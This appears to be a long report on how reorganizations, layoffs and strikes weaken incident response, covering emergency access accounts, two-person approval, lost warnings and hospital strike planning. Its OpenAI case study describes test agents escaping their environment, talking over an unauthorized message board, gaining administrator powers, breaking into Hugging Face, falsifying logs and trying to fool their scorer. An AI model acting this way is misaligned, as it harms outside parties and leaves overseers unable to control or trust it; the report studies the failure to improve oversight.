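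This risk grows with the number of people leaving. To illustrate with an invented rate, suppose that one departing reviewer in 500 would misuse their access. If one person leaves, the chance of misuse is 0.2%, but if 100 leave, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is about 18%. Most people who leave probably do nothing seriously wrong.

At xAI, the person who misused access may not have been leaving the company. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X, and Grok then answered unrelated questions by discussing claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorized and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review, according to the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

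Grok's strange answers stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the answers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company promised to publish its prompts and add checks to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised to set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed, which suggests that it had no such team before.

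VentureBeat notes that xAI didn't say who made the change or how it got through. Grok's output blaming a "rogue employee" is not evidence of who did it. Outsiders can conclude only that a change to one piece of text altered Grok's answers across X, and that somebody could make it without the required review. In a leadership fight, it might be unclear whether such a change was unauthorized, because each side could claim the right to approve it.

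Removing access too early can leave nobody able to respond. Microsoft warns that this can happen in Entra, a service many organizations use to manage logins. An organization can require administrators to request their powers each time they need them, and require another person to approve each request. If all the approvers have left and no administrator's powers are active, nobody can approve a request and the organization is effectively locked out. This warning is about how the software works, and public examples of a layoff locking out an AI company's responders are hard to find.

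If OpenAI's leaders had seen the resignation threat as a security risk, they would have had to decide whether to cut off access for the staff who made it. About 700 people had said they might leave, probably including many of the engineers who kept the service running. Cutting off their access would have caused much of the loss the company feared. Leaving it in place meant trusting people who were openly fighting the board, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, they didn't abuse that trust.

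Dealing with permissions separately is safer. Before disabling someone's login, the company can list that person's permissions, check that at least two people who are staying have the same ones, and have them test their access. Someone working out a notice period could keep access to case files but need a colleague's approval to ban prominent accounts or change a system prompt. A company is unlikely to get this done on the afternoon of a layoff unless it already has a current list of permissions.

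### Emergency accounts

Emergency accounts give responders the break-glass access that OpenAI lacked in its December 2024 outage. Microsoft recommends at least two, normally not tied to any one person. Their credentials can be physical security keys kept in fireproof safes at separate locations. These credentials should work differently from everyday logins, so that the same fault doesn't disable both, and should never expire from lack of use.

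Microsoft also advises organizations to test the accounts at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff, and to change a safe's combination when someone with access leaves. Without tests, an organization may find out during a crisis that its emergency credentials have expired or that someone has disabled the accounts, according to Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*. An AI company should probably also test whether staff can use the accounts for safety tasks such as restoring a classifier or suspending a user, because an account set up only for repairing servers may not have those permissions.

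Where responders can use these accounts matters too. Google generally restricts emergency access to its reliability engineers, and one kind works only from particular rooms with extra physical security, according to Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in *Design for Least Privilege*. The room requirement makes this access harder to steal, but access tied to a room would have been of little use in a week like OpenAI's, when most staff were at home. Microsoft suggests individual emergency accounts as an alternative. Administrators can use them remotely, and the records show who did what, but the company has to replace an account whenever its holder leaves.

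Someone who can bypass the normal controls in an emergency can also do so for bad reasons. Microsoft therefore recommends sending an alert each time someone signs in to an emergency account and reviewing the sign-in afterwards. At Google, a team may go over the previous week's emergency access at its regular meeting. Barrett and colleagues argue that teammates can recognize a well-disguised action that an outsider would miss. In a leadership fight, though, the whole team may be on the same side, so it would be wise to send a copy of the records to someone outside the team.

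### Two-person approval

Google requires a second person to approve risky actions, a rule it calls multi-party authorization. The rule catches honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and it forces an outside attacker to compromise two people or trick one of them. If it had covered Trump's Twitter account in 2017, Duysak would have needed a colleague's approval to deactivate it.

But requiring a second person's approval adds little protection if that person can't refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. The pressure would be worse during a leadership fight, when the manager might be running the company within days. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some approvals.

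Two-person approval also becomes harder to get as a team shrinks. Suppose each qualified person is reachable 80% of the time, independently of the others. At least two people are reachable 99.3% of the time in a team of five, 89.6% in a team of three, and 64% in a team of two. If one person's decision were enough, a team of three could act 99.2% of the time. In practice, people are often unavailable at the same hours, especially at night, so a small team would probably do worse.

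It therefore makes sense to let one responder take steps that limit harm and are easy to reverse, such as suspending an ordinary account or restoring yesterday's classifier. Deleting evidence or switching off a filter for severe harms should still take two people. Twitter reversed the deactivation of Trump's account within minutes, but users were alarmed that one worker could silence a president, so that case doesn't fit neatly into either group. A list of accounts that need a second approval would cover such cases, as long as it stays short enough that a responder working alone at night can still suspend some important users.

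## Warnings and investigations during reorganizations and dismissals

In a large company, the person who first notices a danger often works on a different team from the person with the authority to stop it, and a reorganization can keep the warning from getting from one to the other. Investigations can also be disrupted, because they can last for months and the people who started one may leave or be dismissed before it ends.

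### How a warning gets lost

Warnings can get lost through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose a researcher sees a model doing something odd but mentions it only in a team chat, because security isn't the researcher's job. A week later, an on-call engineer looks into an alert about the same model, finds that it came from an authorized test, and closes the case. A third team later repairs a server that the model has damaged and opens a new case without finding the old one, so nobody connects the three observations.

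Warnings can also lose information each time one person passes them to another. Suppose, in an invented example, that a warning goes from an observer to an on-call engineer, a team lead, and finally someone who can halt the work. If the important part survives each handoff 90% of the time, the warning arrives intact about 73% of the time. If a reorganization leaves people unsure whom to tell and the rate per handoff drops to 70%, only 34% of warnings arrive intact. Adding a second, independent route with the same 70% rate would raise the chance of an intact warning arriving to 57%. It therefore makes sense to let anyone who sees a danger contact the incident commander directly, as well as telling their own manager.

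### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, was also involved. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

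| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
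| 4–5 July | A shared internal server fails under the agents' activity | Responders find that agents have gained administrator powers, take the server offline and add restrictions |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
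| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and make the link | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym and cuts the research network's outside connections |
| 21–29 July | OpenAI discloses the incident on 21 July | It stops all work with the main model by 25 July and shuts down one more related version on 29 July |

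OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed the problem in late May or whom that team told. The next warning, on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, reached people who could have recommended stopping the test. Models that are trying to exploit security flaws will naturally set off security alerts, so responders may have taken this one as a sign that the test was working, which would help explain their advice. But they had also found that the agents were communicating through an unauthorized channel, which was not part of the test.

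The server failure led to a much stronger response than the alert had. As with other outages, people noticed it because something stopped working. Responders had found the agents' message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about it or understand how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

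OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the attack if the agents had stopped on 13 July. The alert of 19 July concerned their later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. It had also already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. A fuller exchange on 17 July might have revealed the link three days sooner, although Hugging Face may not have found the server's name by that date.

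OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the first observation in May. It admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It attributes the delay partly to organizational problems, saying that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incidents and that recognizing it took knowledge from several specialist teams.

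### Would production safeguards have helped?

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to models that customers use, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It claims those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Running the models with the standard instructions and software from one of its products could also cut their tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

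These results come from OpenAI itself and concern an attack it already understood. They are more reassuring about its products than about its internal testing. OpenAI could not have run this test as intended with its production classifiers on, because they block dangerous hacking tasks. Even a flag might not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

OpenAI has since added monitors that examine the models' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the agents' activity was real, so this rule would probably have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe.

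OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. This would be most useful to a short-staffed company, because a missed page would not leave the test running. OpenAI also plans to state which teams must take part in a response and who may decide to pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It will have to update those lists whenever it reorganizes, or the pages will go to people who have changed jobs.

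### Changes at the top of OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI was reorganizing its safety teams that summer. On 11 July, the day the break-in at Hugging Face began, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relayed a *Wired* report that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

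The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides describe senior staff with responsibility for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job, so part of the dispute is about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Neither account makes clear whether anyone is responsible for connecting a cybersecurity warning with odd behaviour that a different group has noticed, which matters more to a responder.

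The order of events does not show that these changes caused OpenAI to miss the warnings. The observation in May and the decision on 27 June came before the news of Heidecke's departure, and the reported end of the preparedness team came after OpenAI had contained the incident. OpenAI also does not say that Heidecke's group handled the alerts. Staff may have known about the reorganization for weeks and been distracted by it, but no public evidence shows this. The changes could more plausibly have affected the investigation, which was under way when the preparedness work reportedly moved to other teams.

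### The October dismissals

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent nonprofit OpenAI brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

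OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what each person had done. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and pointed out that talking to METR was his job.

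Korbak, Wang and Balesni had replied to the accusations the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies at the time. Balesni had also been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and consulted his managers throughout.

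Wang's case instead concerns access to an executive's email. The letter says that she had permission to use it for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department did not. It also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right because neither the policies nor the messages are public. Both could be partly right, since a general rule on confidential information can be clear even when it is unclear how it applies to a new kind of investigation. Balesni also believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI rejects that, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle it.

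METR had already published its findings in late August, so the dismissals could not have disrupted that inquiry, but they could make the next one harder. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues are now afraid to work with outsiders as they used to, and fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. Their letter gives no example of this happening. But employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably withhold some information that an investigator needs and the company would have been happy to release. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety groups.

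### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

An investigation that lasts for months needs one person responsible for getting every open question answered, logs that nobody has deleted or altered, and contacts inside the company whom outsiders trust. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how important the logs and contacts are.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also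 spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 agent records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method can miss agents that behaved differently. When the investigators pointed out the data's limits, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators say both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. Their conclusions would have been weaker if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days.

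In July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that the models seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. These findings are good evidence that the investigators did more than repeat what the company told them.

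The logs lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to check the method. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained powers that might have let them change it. METR thinks they probably didn't change it, but can't rule it out. An earlier copy on a separate system would have removed the doubt. OpenAI did preserve the storage of the server that it took offline on 5 July, before it knew of any attack on Hugging Face.

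Other limits came from the agreement with OpenAI. The company limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May observation and the 19 July alert. The 27 June decision fell within that period, but OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope. The inquiry therefore can't explain why staff let the test continue or why leaders didn't know about the message board. Nearly everything public about those failures comes from OpenAI. METR did not see the company's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

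OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the findings, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says these deletions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

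METR also openly acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and negotiations over deletions. It stands by its conclusions. An inquiry that a company can decline to repeat will always face this pressure, even if the investigators are honest and unpaid.

A company also has legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public AI models, though it believes attackers reached no sensitive information in either. Confidential records about a model with strong hacking abilities would be a valuable target. Investigators can reduce the risk by working at the company's offices, as these did.

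The inquiry provides strong evidence about what the agents did but almost none about how OpenAI responded. To examine the response, investigators would have to see the alerts, the notes in each case file and the messages between teams. They would also have to interview the people who were on call on 27 June, some of whom may leave the company before anyone interviews them.

### Lessons from nuclear plants and aviation

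David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* in early October. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face incident as one example.

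According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants by using layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster. Had this approach been in place on 27 June, a second person from another team might have had to review the decision to continue within a day, and might have asked why agents in separate tests were communicating at all.

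Layers of backup require staff, and during layoffs a manager looking for savings may keep only one of two employees who check the same thing. US nuclear plants have less freedom to do this because regulators require a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. AI companies have no equivalent rule for the people who monitor their tests.

The comparison has limits because nuclear engineers work with well-understood physics and designs that change slowly, while an AI company may not know what a new model can do until it tests it. Some trial and error is therefore hard to avoid, and ExploitGym was an attempt to find dangerous abilities before release. But the incident harmed another company during such a test, which supports Robinson's point that experiments need more than one barrier.

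OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it shelved the launch of a model that had failed its own safety tests. This is some evidence that safety concerns can override a launch date, but it is little evidence about pre-launch testing.

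Aviation offers a closer model for investigations. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, so the evidence doesn't depend on the aircraft or its crew surviving. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't run or regulate airlines. An airline can't choose which dates the board's investigators examine or end the inquiry by firing an employee who talks to them. No AI company has to accept an arrangement quite like this.

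### Handing over an open investigation

An investigation may change owners several times over months, and each new owner has to understand decisions made by people who have left. The on-call handover described earlier only passes command from one shift to the next, often for an incident that will end within hours. No AI company appears to have published a template for handing over an investigation, so the contents below are suggestions drawn from the Hugging Face case.

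| Part of the file | What the new owner should receive |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The names of the owner and a deputy, and the time when responsibility passes |
| Current danger | What is still running, what responders have stopped, and who may restart it |
| Timeline | Each alert and decision, who made the decision, and what they knew at the time |
| Evidence | Where the logs are, who can open them, and when automatic deletion would remove them |
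| Open questions | Observations nobody has explained, and explanations the team has rejected, with reasons |
| Outside contacts | Names at affected companies, investigators and authorities, with what the company has told each |
| Sharing rules | What the new owner may share, with whom, and who can approve an exception |
| Promises | Reports, meetings and answers that the company still owes, with dates |

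The timeline should include decisions to do nothing. A useful entry for 27 June would have recorded the advice that the test could continue, the fact that agents were communicating through an unauthorized channel, and what further activity would change the advice. The responders who dealt with the broken server on 5 July could then have read about the message board in the file and told their leaders.

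Scheduled deletion can destroy evidence. If a company deletes logs after 30 days (an invented figure), its records from 26 May would be gone by 25 June, two days before the next alert. The first person to suspect a serious incident should therefore be able to suspend deletion before anyone is assigned to lead the investigation. A copy of the records should go to storage that neither the models under investigation nor any single employee can change.

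Relationships with outsiders are harder to hand over than files because outsiders usually trust a particular person. A departing employee who manages such a relationship can introduce the successor while both are still employed. If the company dismisses that employee without warning, a manager should tell the outsiders the same day who has taken over and whether the old sharing rules still apply. The outside auditors that OpenAI has agreed to hire under a White House accord will also need to know this. It is safer to have two employees manage each relationship from the start, ideally from different teams, and to have both join every important call.

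A dismissed person's mailbox, notes and private messages may also contain evidence. The company should preserve these before closing the account, and someone other than the manager who ordered the dismissal should check that they are complete. If people disagree about what the person told an investigator, the messages may be the only way to find out who is right.

The owner has to keep the file current, perhaps with a weekly update, because a sudden dismissal leaves no time to write it. A colleague from outside the investigation can test the file by reading it for an hour, then saying what could still cause harm, which question to investigate next and whom to call. If the colleague has to ask the owner for any of these answers, they need to be added to the file.

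## How hospitals keep patients safe during strikes

Hospitals can't close when staff strike, so they have had to work out how to look after patients with fewer people. England has some of the most detailed recent plans. Its health service had 27 strike periods covering 78 days between December 2022 and July 2024, as Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) report in *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024*. Resident doctors, who are qualified doctors still in training, began striking again in July 2025. Their union, the British Medical Association (BMA), agrees safety arrangements with NHS England, the national body that oversees hospitals.

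### Notice and forecasts

British unions must now give employers ten days' notice of a strike. They had to give 14 until part of the Employment Rights Act 2025 took effect on 18 February 2026, according to Peninsula, which advises employers. A successful ballot now allows strikes for 12 months instead of six. The government's guidance page *Trade union requirements* says unions can also now put less information in their notices.

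American hospitals also get ten days. Under a 1974 law, a union at a private health facility has to give the employer and a federal mediation service the exact date and time in writing. Most other industries get no such warning, as Gruber and Kleiner (2010) explain in *Do Strikes Kill?*

On Friday 27 March 2026, NHS England (2026) wrote to hospitals about a strike that would begin at 7 a.m. on Tuesday 7 April. Because of the Easter weekend, only four of the ten days in between were working days.

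Planners then have to guess who will turn up. HCSA, a smaller doctors' union, told its resident members to work during the BMA's April strike but said they didn't need to tell their employers in advance (HCSA, 2026), so planners may count a doctor who intends to work as absent. NHS England asks local health boards to estimate how many shifts they can fill and to list anything else that could cause problems at the same time, such as an IT upgrade. After each strike, hospitals report how many of the staff due at work took part, which makes the next forecast easier, but a hospital facing its first strike by a particular group has no such record.

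The BMA's *Resident doctors guide to industrial action in England* (2025) tells doctors who are already at work when a strike begins to finish their shift and hand over their patients properly. It also tells strikers not to join a shift halfway through, so a hospital can't count on any of them changing their minds mid-shift.

### Postponing planned care

Postponing routine operations and appointments frees beds and the senior doctors who would have carried them out. Hospitals in England cancelled about a million appointments because of strikes between 2022 and 2024, according to *Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments* (Garner, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2025). For comparison, they cancel about 12 million planned appointments a year for all reasons.

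In July 2025 NHS England told hospitals to keep most planned care going. By November, NHS England's *Industrial action by BMA resident doctors* (2025) required at least 95% of planned care to go ahead. Hospitals could go below 95% only in exceptional circumstances, after consulting their regional office. For the April 2026 strike, NHS England asked hospitals to aim for 95% of the previous Easter's activity and to prioritise urgent surgery, cancer care and patients who had waited a long time.

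Mackey (2026), the chief executive of NHS England, wrote on the last day of that strike that early data showed hospitals had kept about 95% of planned care going. He also acknowledged that maintaining services was getting harder as the dispute went on. The 95% figure does not measure how safe the care was.

The BMA objected to the policy from the start. Healthcare Management's *BMA warns NHS England that its strike plans risk patient safety* reports the union's argument that consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, can't safely provide planned care and cover for residents at the same time. The BMA also expected more cancellations on the day. NHS England defends the policy by saying that mass cancellations have serious consequences for patients too. Both risks are real but hard to compare. A surgeon who is operating can't also cover a ward, while the harm from a postponed operation may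 appear months later, when nobody connects it with the strike.

### Covering the work that can't wait

Emergency departments, maternity units and intensive care have to stay open. According to Wyatt and colleagues, English hospitals prepare by discharging patients who are well enough to leave and sending people with minor problems to other services. Consultants, senior nurses and other experienced staff then do the residents' work.

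Writing for the BMA in *Planning ahead of industrial action*, Dolphin (2025) told hospitals to fill emergency rotas first with consultants and other doctors who weren't striking, including military and academic doctors, and to pay them extra where necessary. But NHS England told hospitals not to adopt the BMA's recommended rates or raise pay in response to a strike.

Residents who don't strike should normally stay in their usual department. A hospital may move a resident to another department if patient safety requires it and nobody else is available, but the official responsible for the resident's training has to approve the move first. The resident also needs supervision and an introduction to the new department.

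Strikers sometimes provide emergency cover themselves. Consultants in England planned a two-day strike for November 2026 and intended to offer "Christmas Day cover", meaning emergency care only, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Consultant doctors in England to strike next month* (2026).

American hospitals often hire replacement nurses instead. Agencies began supplying whole teams of them to New York hospitals in the early 1990s. In 1999, 253 nurses, technicians and other staff struck for 17 days at the 153-bed Central Suffolk Hospital. Managers said that replacements kept every service running normally. The union said health inspectors had told it that the replacements had made six medication errors and that the hospital had sent four of them home as incompetent. Gruber and Kleiner, who recount the strike, don't establish which account was right. After the settlement, the hospital's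 spokeswoman conceded that replacements were not the same as "people who have worked here for five or ten years".

The same union, the New York State Nurses Association, led a much larger strike in early 2026 at Mount Sinai, Montefiore and NewYork-Presbyterian, three of New York City's main hospital groups. The nurses walked out when talks stalled after their contracts expired on 31 December, according to *What happens when nurses go on strike?*

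### The strike days and the recovery

During a strike, hospitals usually coordinate their work from a control room, where managers can see staffing, beds and waiting times together and move people between departments. Before the April 2026 strike, NHS England asked hospitals to review their criteria for declaring a critical incident. It also cancelled routine meetings and released its own clinical staff to help on the wards. Each hospital had to send the previous day's activity data by 11 a.m. Hospitals referred problems they couldn't solve to the regional office, which could arrange help from neighbouring hospitals.

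NHS England also collects figures for the days around a strike, since a hospital can disrupt care by winding down early or restarting slowly. In November 2025 it collected them from two days before the strike until the day after it ended, and asked hospitals to plan how to keep activity up in the following weeks.

Hospitals also need a recovery plan for when a strike is called off. On Saturday 13 June 2026, the BMA suspended a strike due to begin on Monday. NHS England's *Update on planned BMA resident doctor industrial action* (2026) asked hospitals to cancel the extra shifts they had arranged and restore cancelled appointments, but acknowledged that this would be hard on a Sunday and expected most of the improvement from Tuesday onwards. Hospitals had much more notice in November, when the consultants' committee decided on the 10th to pause a strike planned for the 25th, leaving two weeks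 to rebook patients (*Consultant strike in England 'paused' to allow government negotiations*, 2026).

### Asking strikers to come back

A derogation is an agreement that some strikers will return to work for a limited time to keep patients safe. NHS England's *Patient safety mitigation process ahead of industrial action* (2025) sets out how to request one. The clinical director of the affected service tries to solve the problem first, then the hospital's medical director, then the regional medical director. If none of them can, a national team reviews the request and may send it to the British Medical Association (BMA). The hospital may contact strikers only after the BMA approves.

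In July 2025, NHS England said it would consider requests for derogations to cover major incidents, emergency care, essential cancer care and treatment that couldn't wait, such as some planned caesarean sections, but not routine care. Hospitals couldn't apply until the strike had begun, because derogations are for dangers that their plans failed to prevent.

A hospital's request to call strikers back to work can go through five stages. If each took 20 minutes (an invented figure), the answer would take an hour and 40 minutes. That is too slow after a bombing or a train crash, so both sides accept an exception for mass casualties. The hospital can then call strikers back directly while it sends the request through the usual stages. The BMA calls this a "failsafe bypass" and says it will audit its use.

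The BMA and NHS England disagree about what a hospital must do before it asks for a derogation. Dolphin warned that the BMA would refuse one if the hospital hadn't tried to redeploy or pay non-striking doctors to cover emergencies, or if it was continuing non-emergency work that tied up suitable staff. NHS England had told hospitals to keep 95% of planned care and not to raise pay because of the strike. A hospital that followed those instructions closely could give the BMA grounds to refuse.

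*NHS chiefs and BMA in row over patient safety during doctors’ strike* describes one refused request and reports that unnamed NHS sources accused the BMA of an "increasingly hardline approach". The BMA rejected a claim that it demanded higher pay for strikers who returned, saying the higher rates were for non-striking doctors who took extra shifts, according to Healthcare Management's *Row erupts over BMA derogation refusals*.

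The BMA's conditions give hospitals a good reason to postpone work before they ask for help. But a refusal doesn't help a patient in danger, even if the hospital planned badly. Neither side is neutral, and a hospital could use derogations to weaken a strike. A senior doctor both sides chose beforehand might judge urgent requests better.

The law no longer gives employers an alternative to derogations, which depend on the union and the employer reaching an agreement and keeping to it. Britain repealed the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023 on 18 December 2025, and employers had seldom used it before then, according to Chronias in *Employment Rights Act 2025 essentials*.

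### Higher death rates in New York

Gruber and Kleiner studied 50 strikes by nurses at 43 hospitals in New York State between 1983 and 2004. They compared patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times and with patients at other hospitals in the region. These comparisons account for lasting differences between hospitals and for changes that affected the whole region.

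About 1.86% of patients normally died in hospital within ten days of admission. The rate was 0.36 percentage points higher for patients admitted during a strike, a relative increase of 19.4%. Hospitals admitted 38,228 patients during the strikes, so this comes to about 138 extra deaths. Readmissions within 30 days rose by 6.5%. The journal version, *Do Strikes Kill?* (2012), gives smaller increases of 18.3% for deaths and 5.7% for readmissions, but news coverage of the 2026 strike still quoted the older mortality figure.

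The working paper also estimates 344 extra readmissions, but this number is less reliable because Gruber and Kleiner had readmission data for only 14 of the 50 strikes and appear to have applied the result to patients from all of them.

The strikes probably caused most of the increase in deaths. Death rates weren't already rising at these hospitals in the 20 days before a strike, and patients admitted during strikes were about as old and as ill as usual. Results at neighbouring hospitals didn't improve, as they might have if those hospitals had taken the healthier patients. The increase was also clearest among patients whose conditions need a lot of nursing.

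Patients stayed in hospital about as long as usual and had about as many procedures, so the problem was probably the quality of their care rather than the amount. Nurses are often the first to notice that a patient is getting worse, and a hospital can perform the right operation and still miss a complication afterward.

Hiring replacement nurses didn't prevent the rise in deaths. In the 13 strikes where news reports mentioned replacements, admissions hardly fell, and the death rate rose by 0.31 percentage points. In the other strikes, admissions fell by more than 55%, and the death rate rose by 0.35 points. A hospital that would normally admit 1,000 patients during the strike would therefore have about three extra deaths with replacements and fewer than two without. This doesn't prove that closing beds is safer, because many of the patients it turned away probably went to other hospitals.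 Across the region, total admissions didn't fall, and deaths rose slightly.

The study counts only deaths in hospital, so some of the increase could be patients who would otherwise have died soon after leaving. More than half of the strikes took place in 1990 or earlier, and hospitals have changed a lot since.

### No clear effect across other strikes

*The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies of deaths in hospital, including Gruber and Kleiner's. The pooled risk of death was 9% lower during strikes than at other times, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% lower to 31% higher. These results show no clear effect, but they don't rule out an increase as large as the one in New York.

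Essex and colleagues also attributed 98% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance, and rated the certainty of the evidence as "very low". They tested whether country, profession, strike length or number of hospitals explained these differences, and found no significant effect. But the 17 studies included only three nurses' strikes, so the analysis had little chance of detecting a difference between nurses and doctors.

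Many studies are too small to detect a moderate effect. One study of a five-day nurses' strike in Boston in 2017, during which the hospital hired replacements, found no significant change in emergency department deaths. The department saw about 46,000 patients a year, or roughly 630 in five days. If 1% of them normally died (an invented rate), an 18% increase would mean about one extra death, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

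Death rates also don't measure other kinds of harm. *The impact of strike action on patient morbidity*, a separate review by Essex, Milligan and colleagues (2022), covers 15 studies of outcomes such as blood pressure control. Most found a neutral or mixed effect. Three found that patients did worse and one found that they did better, but all four effects were small.

### Emergency departments in England

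The English studies of recent strikes mostly measure how long patients waited. Wyatt and colleagues compared strike days with ordinary days, using about 3.9 million visits to 20 large emergency departments between August 2022 and July 2024. They adjusted for factors including the patients' age, urgency and main complaint.

| Who was on strike | Change in average time in the emergency department |
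|---|---|
| Resident doctors | −12.6% |
| Consultants | −5.6% |
| Residents and consultants together | +7.2% |
| Paramedics | −4.5% |
| Nurses | No significant change |

Patients were also slightly less likely to be admitted when residents were on strike, perhaps because consultants were more confident about sending people home. But much of the improvement on those days remained unexplained. Stays were longer when both groups struck, which fits the idea that consultants had been making up for the missing residents, although that result comes from only four days.

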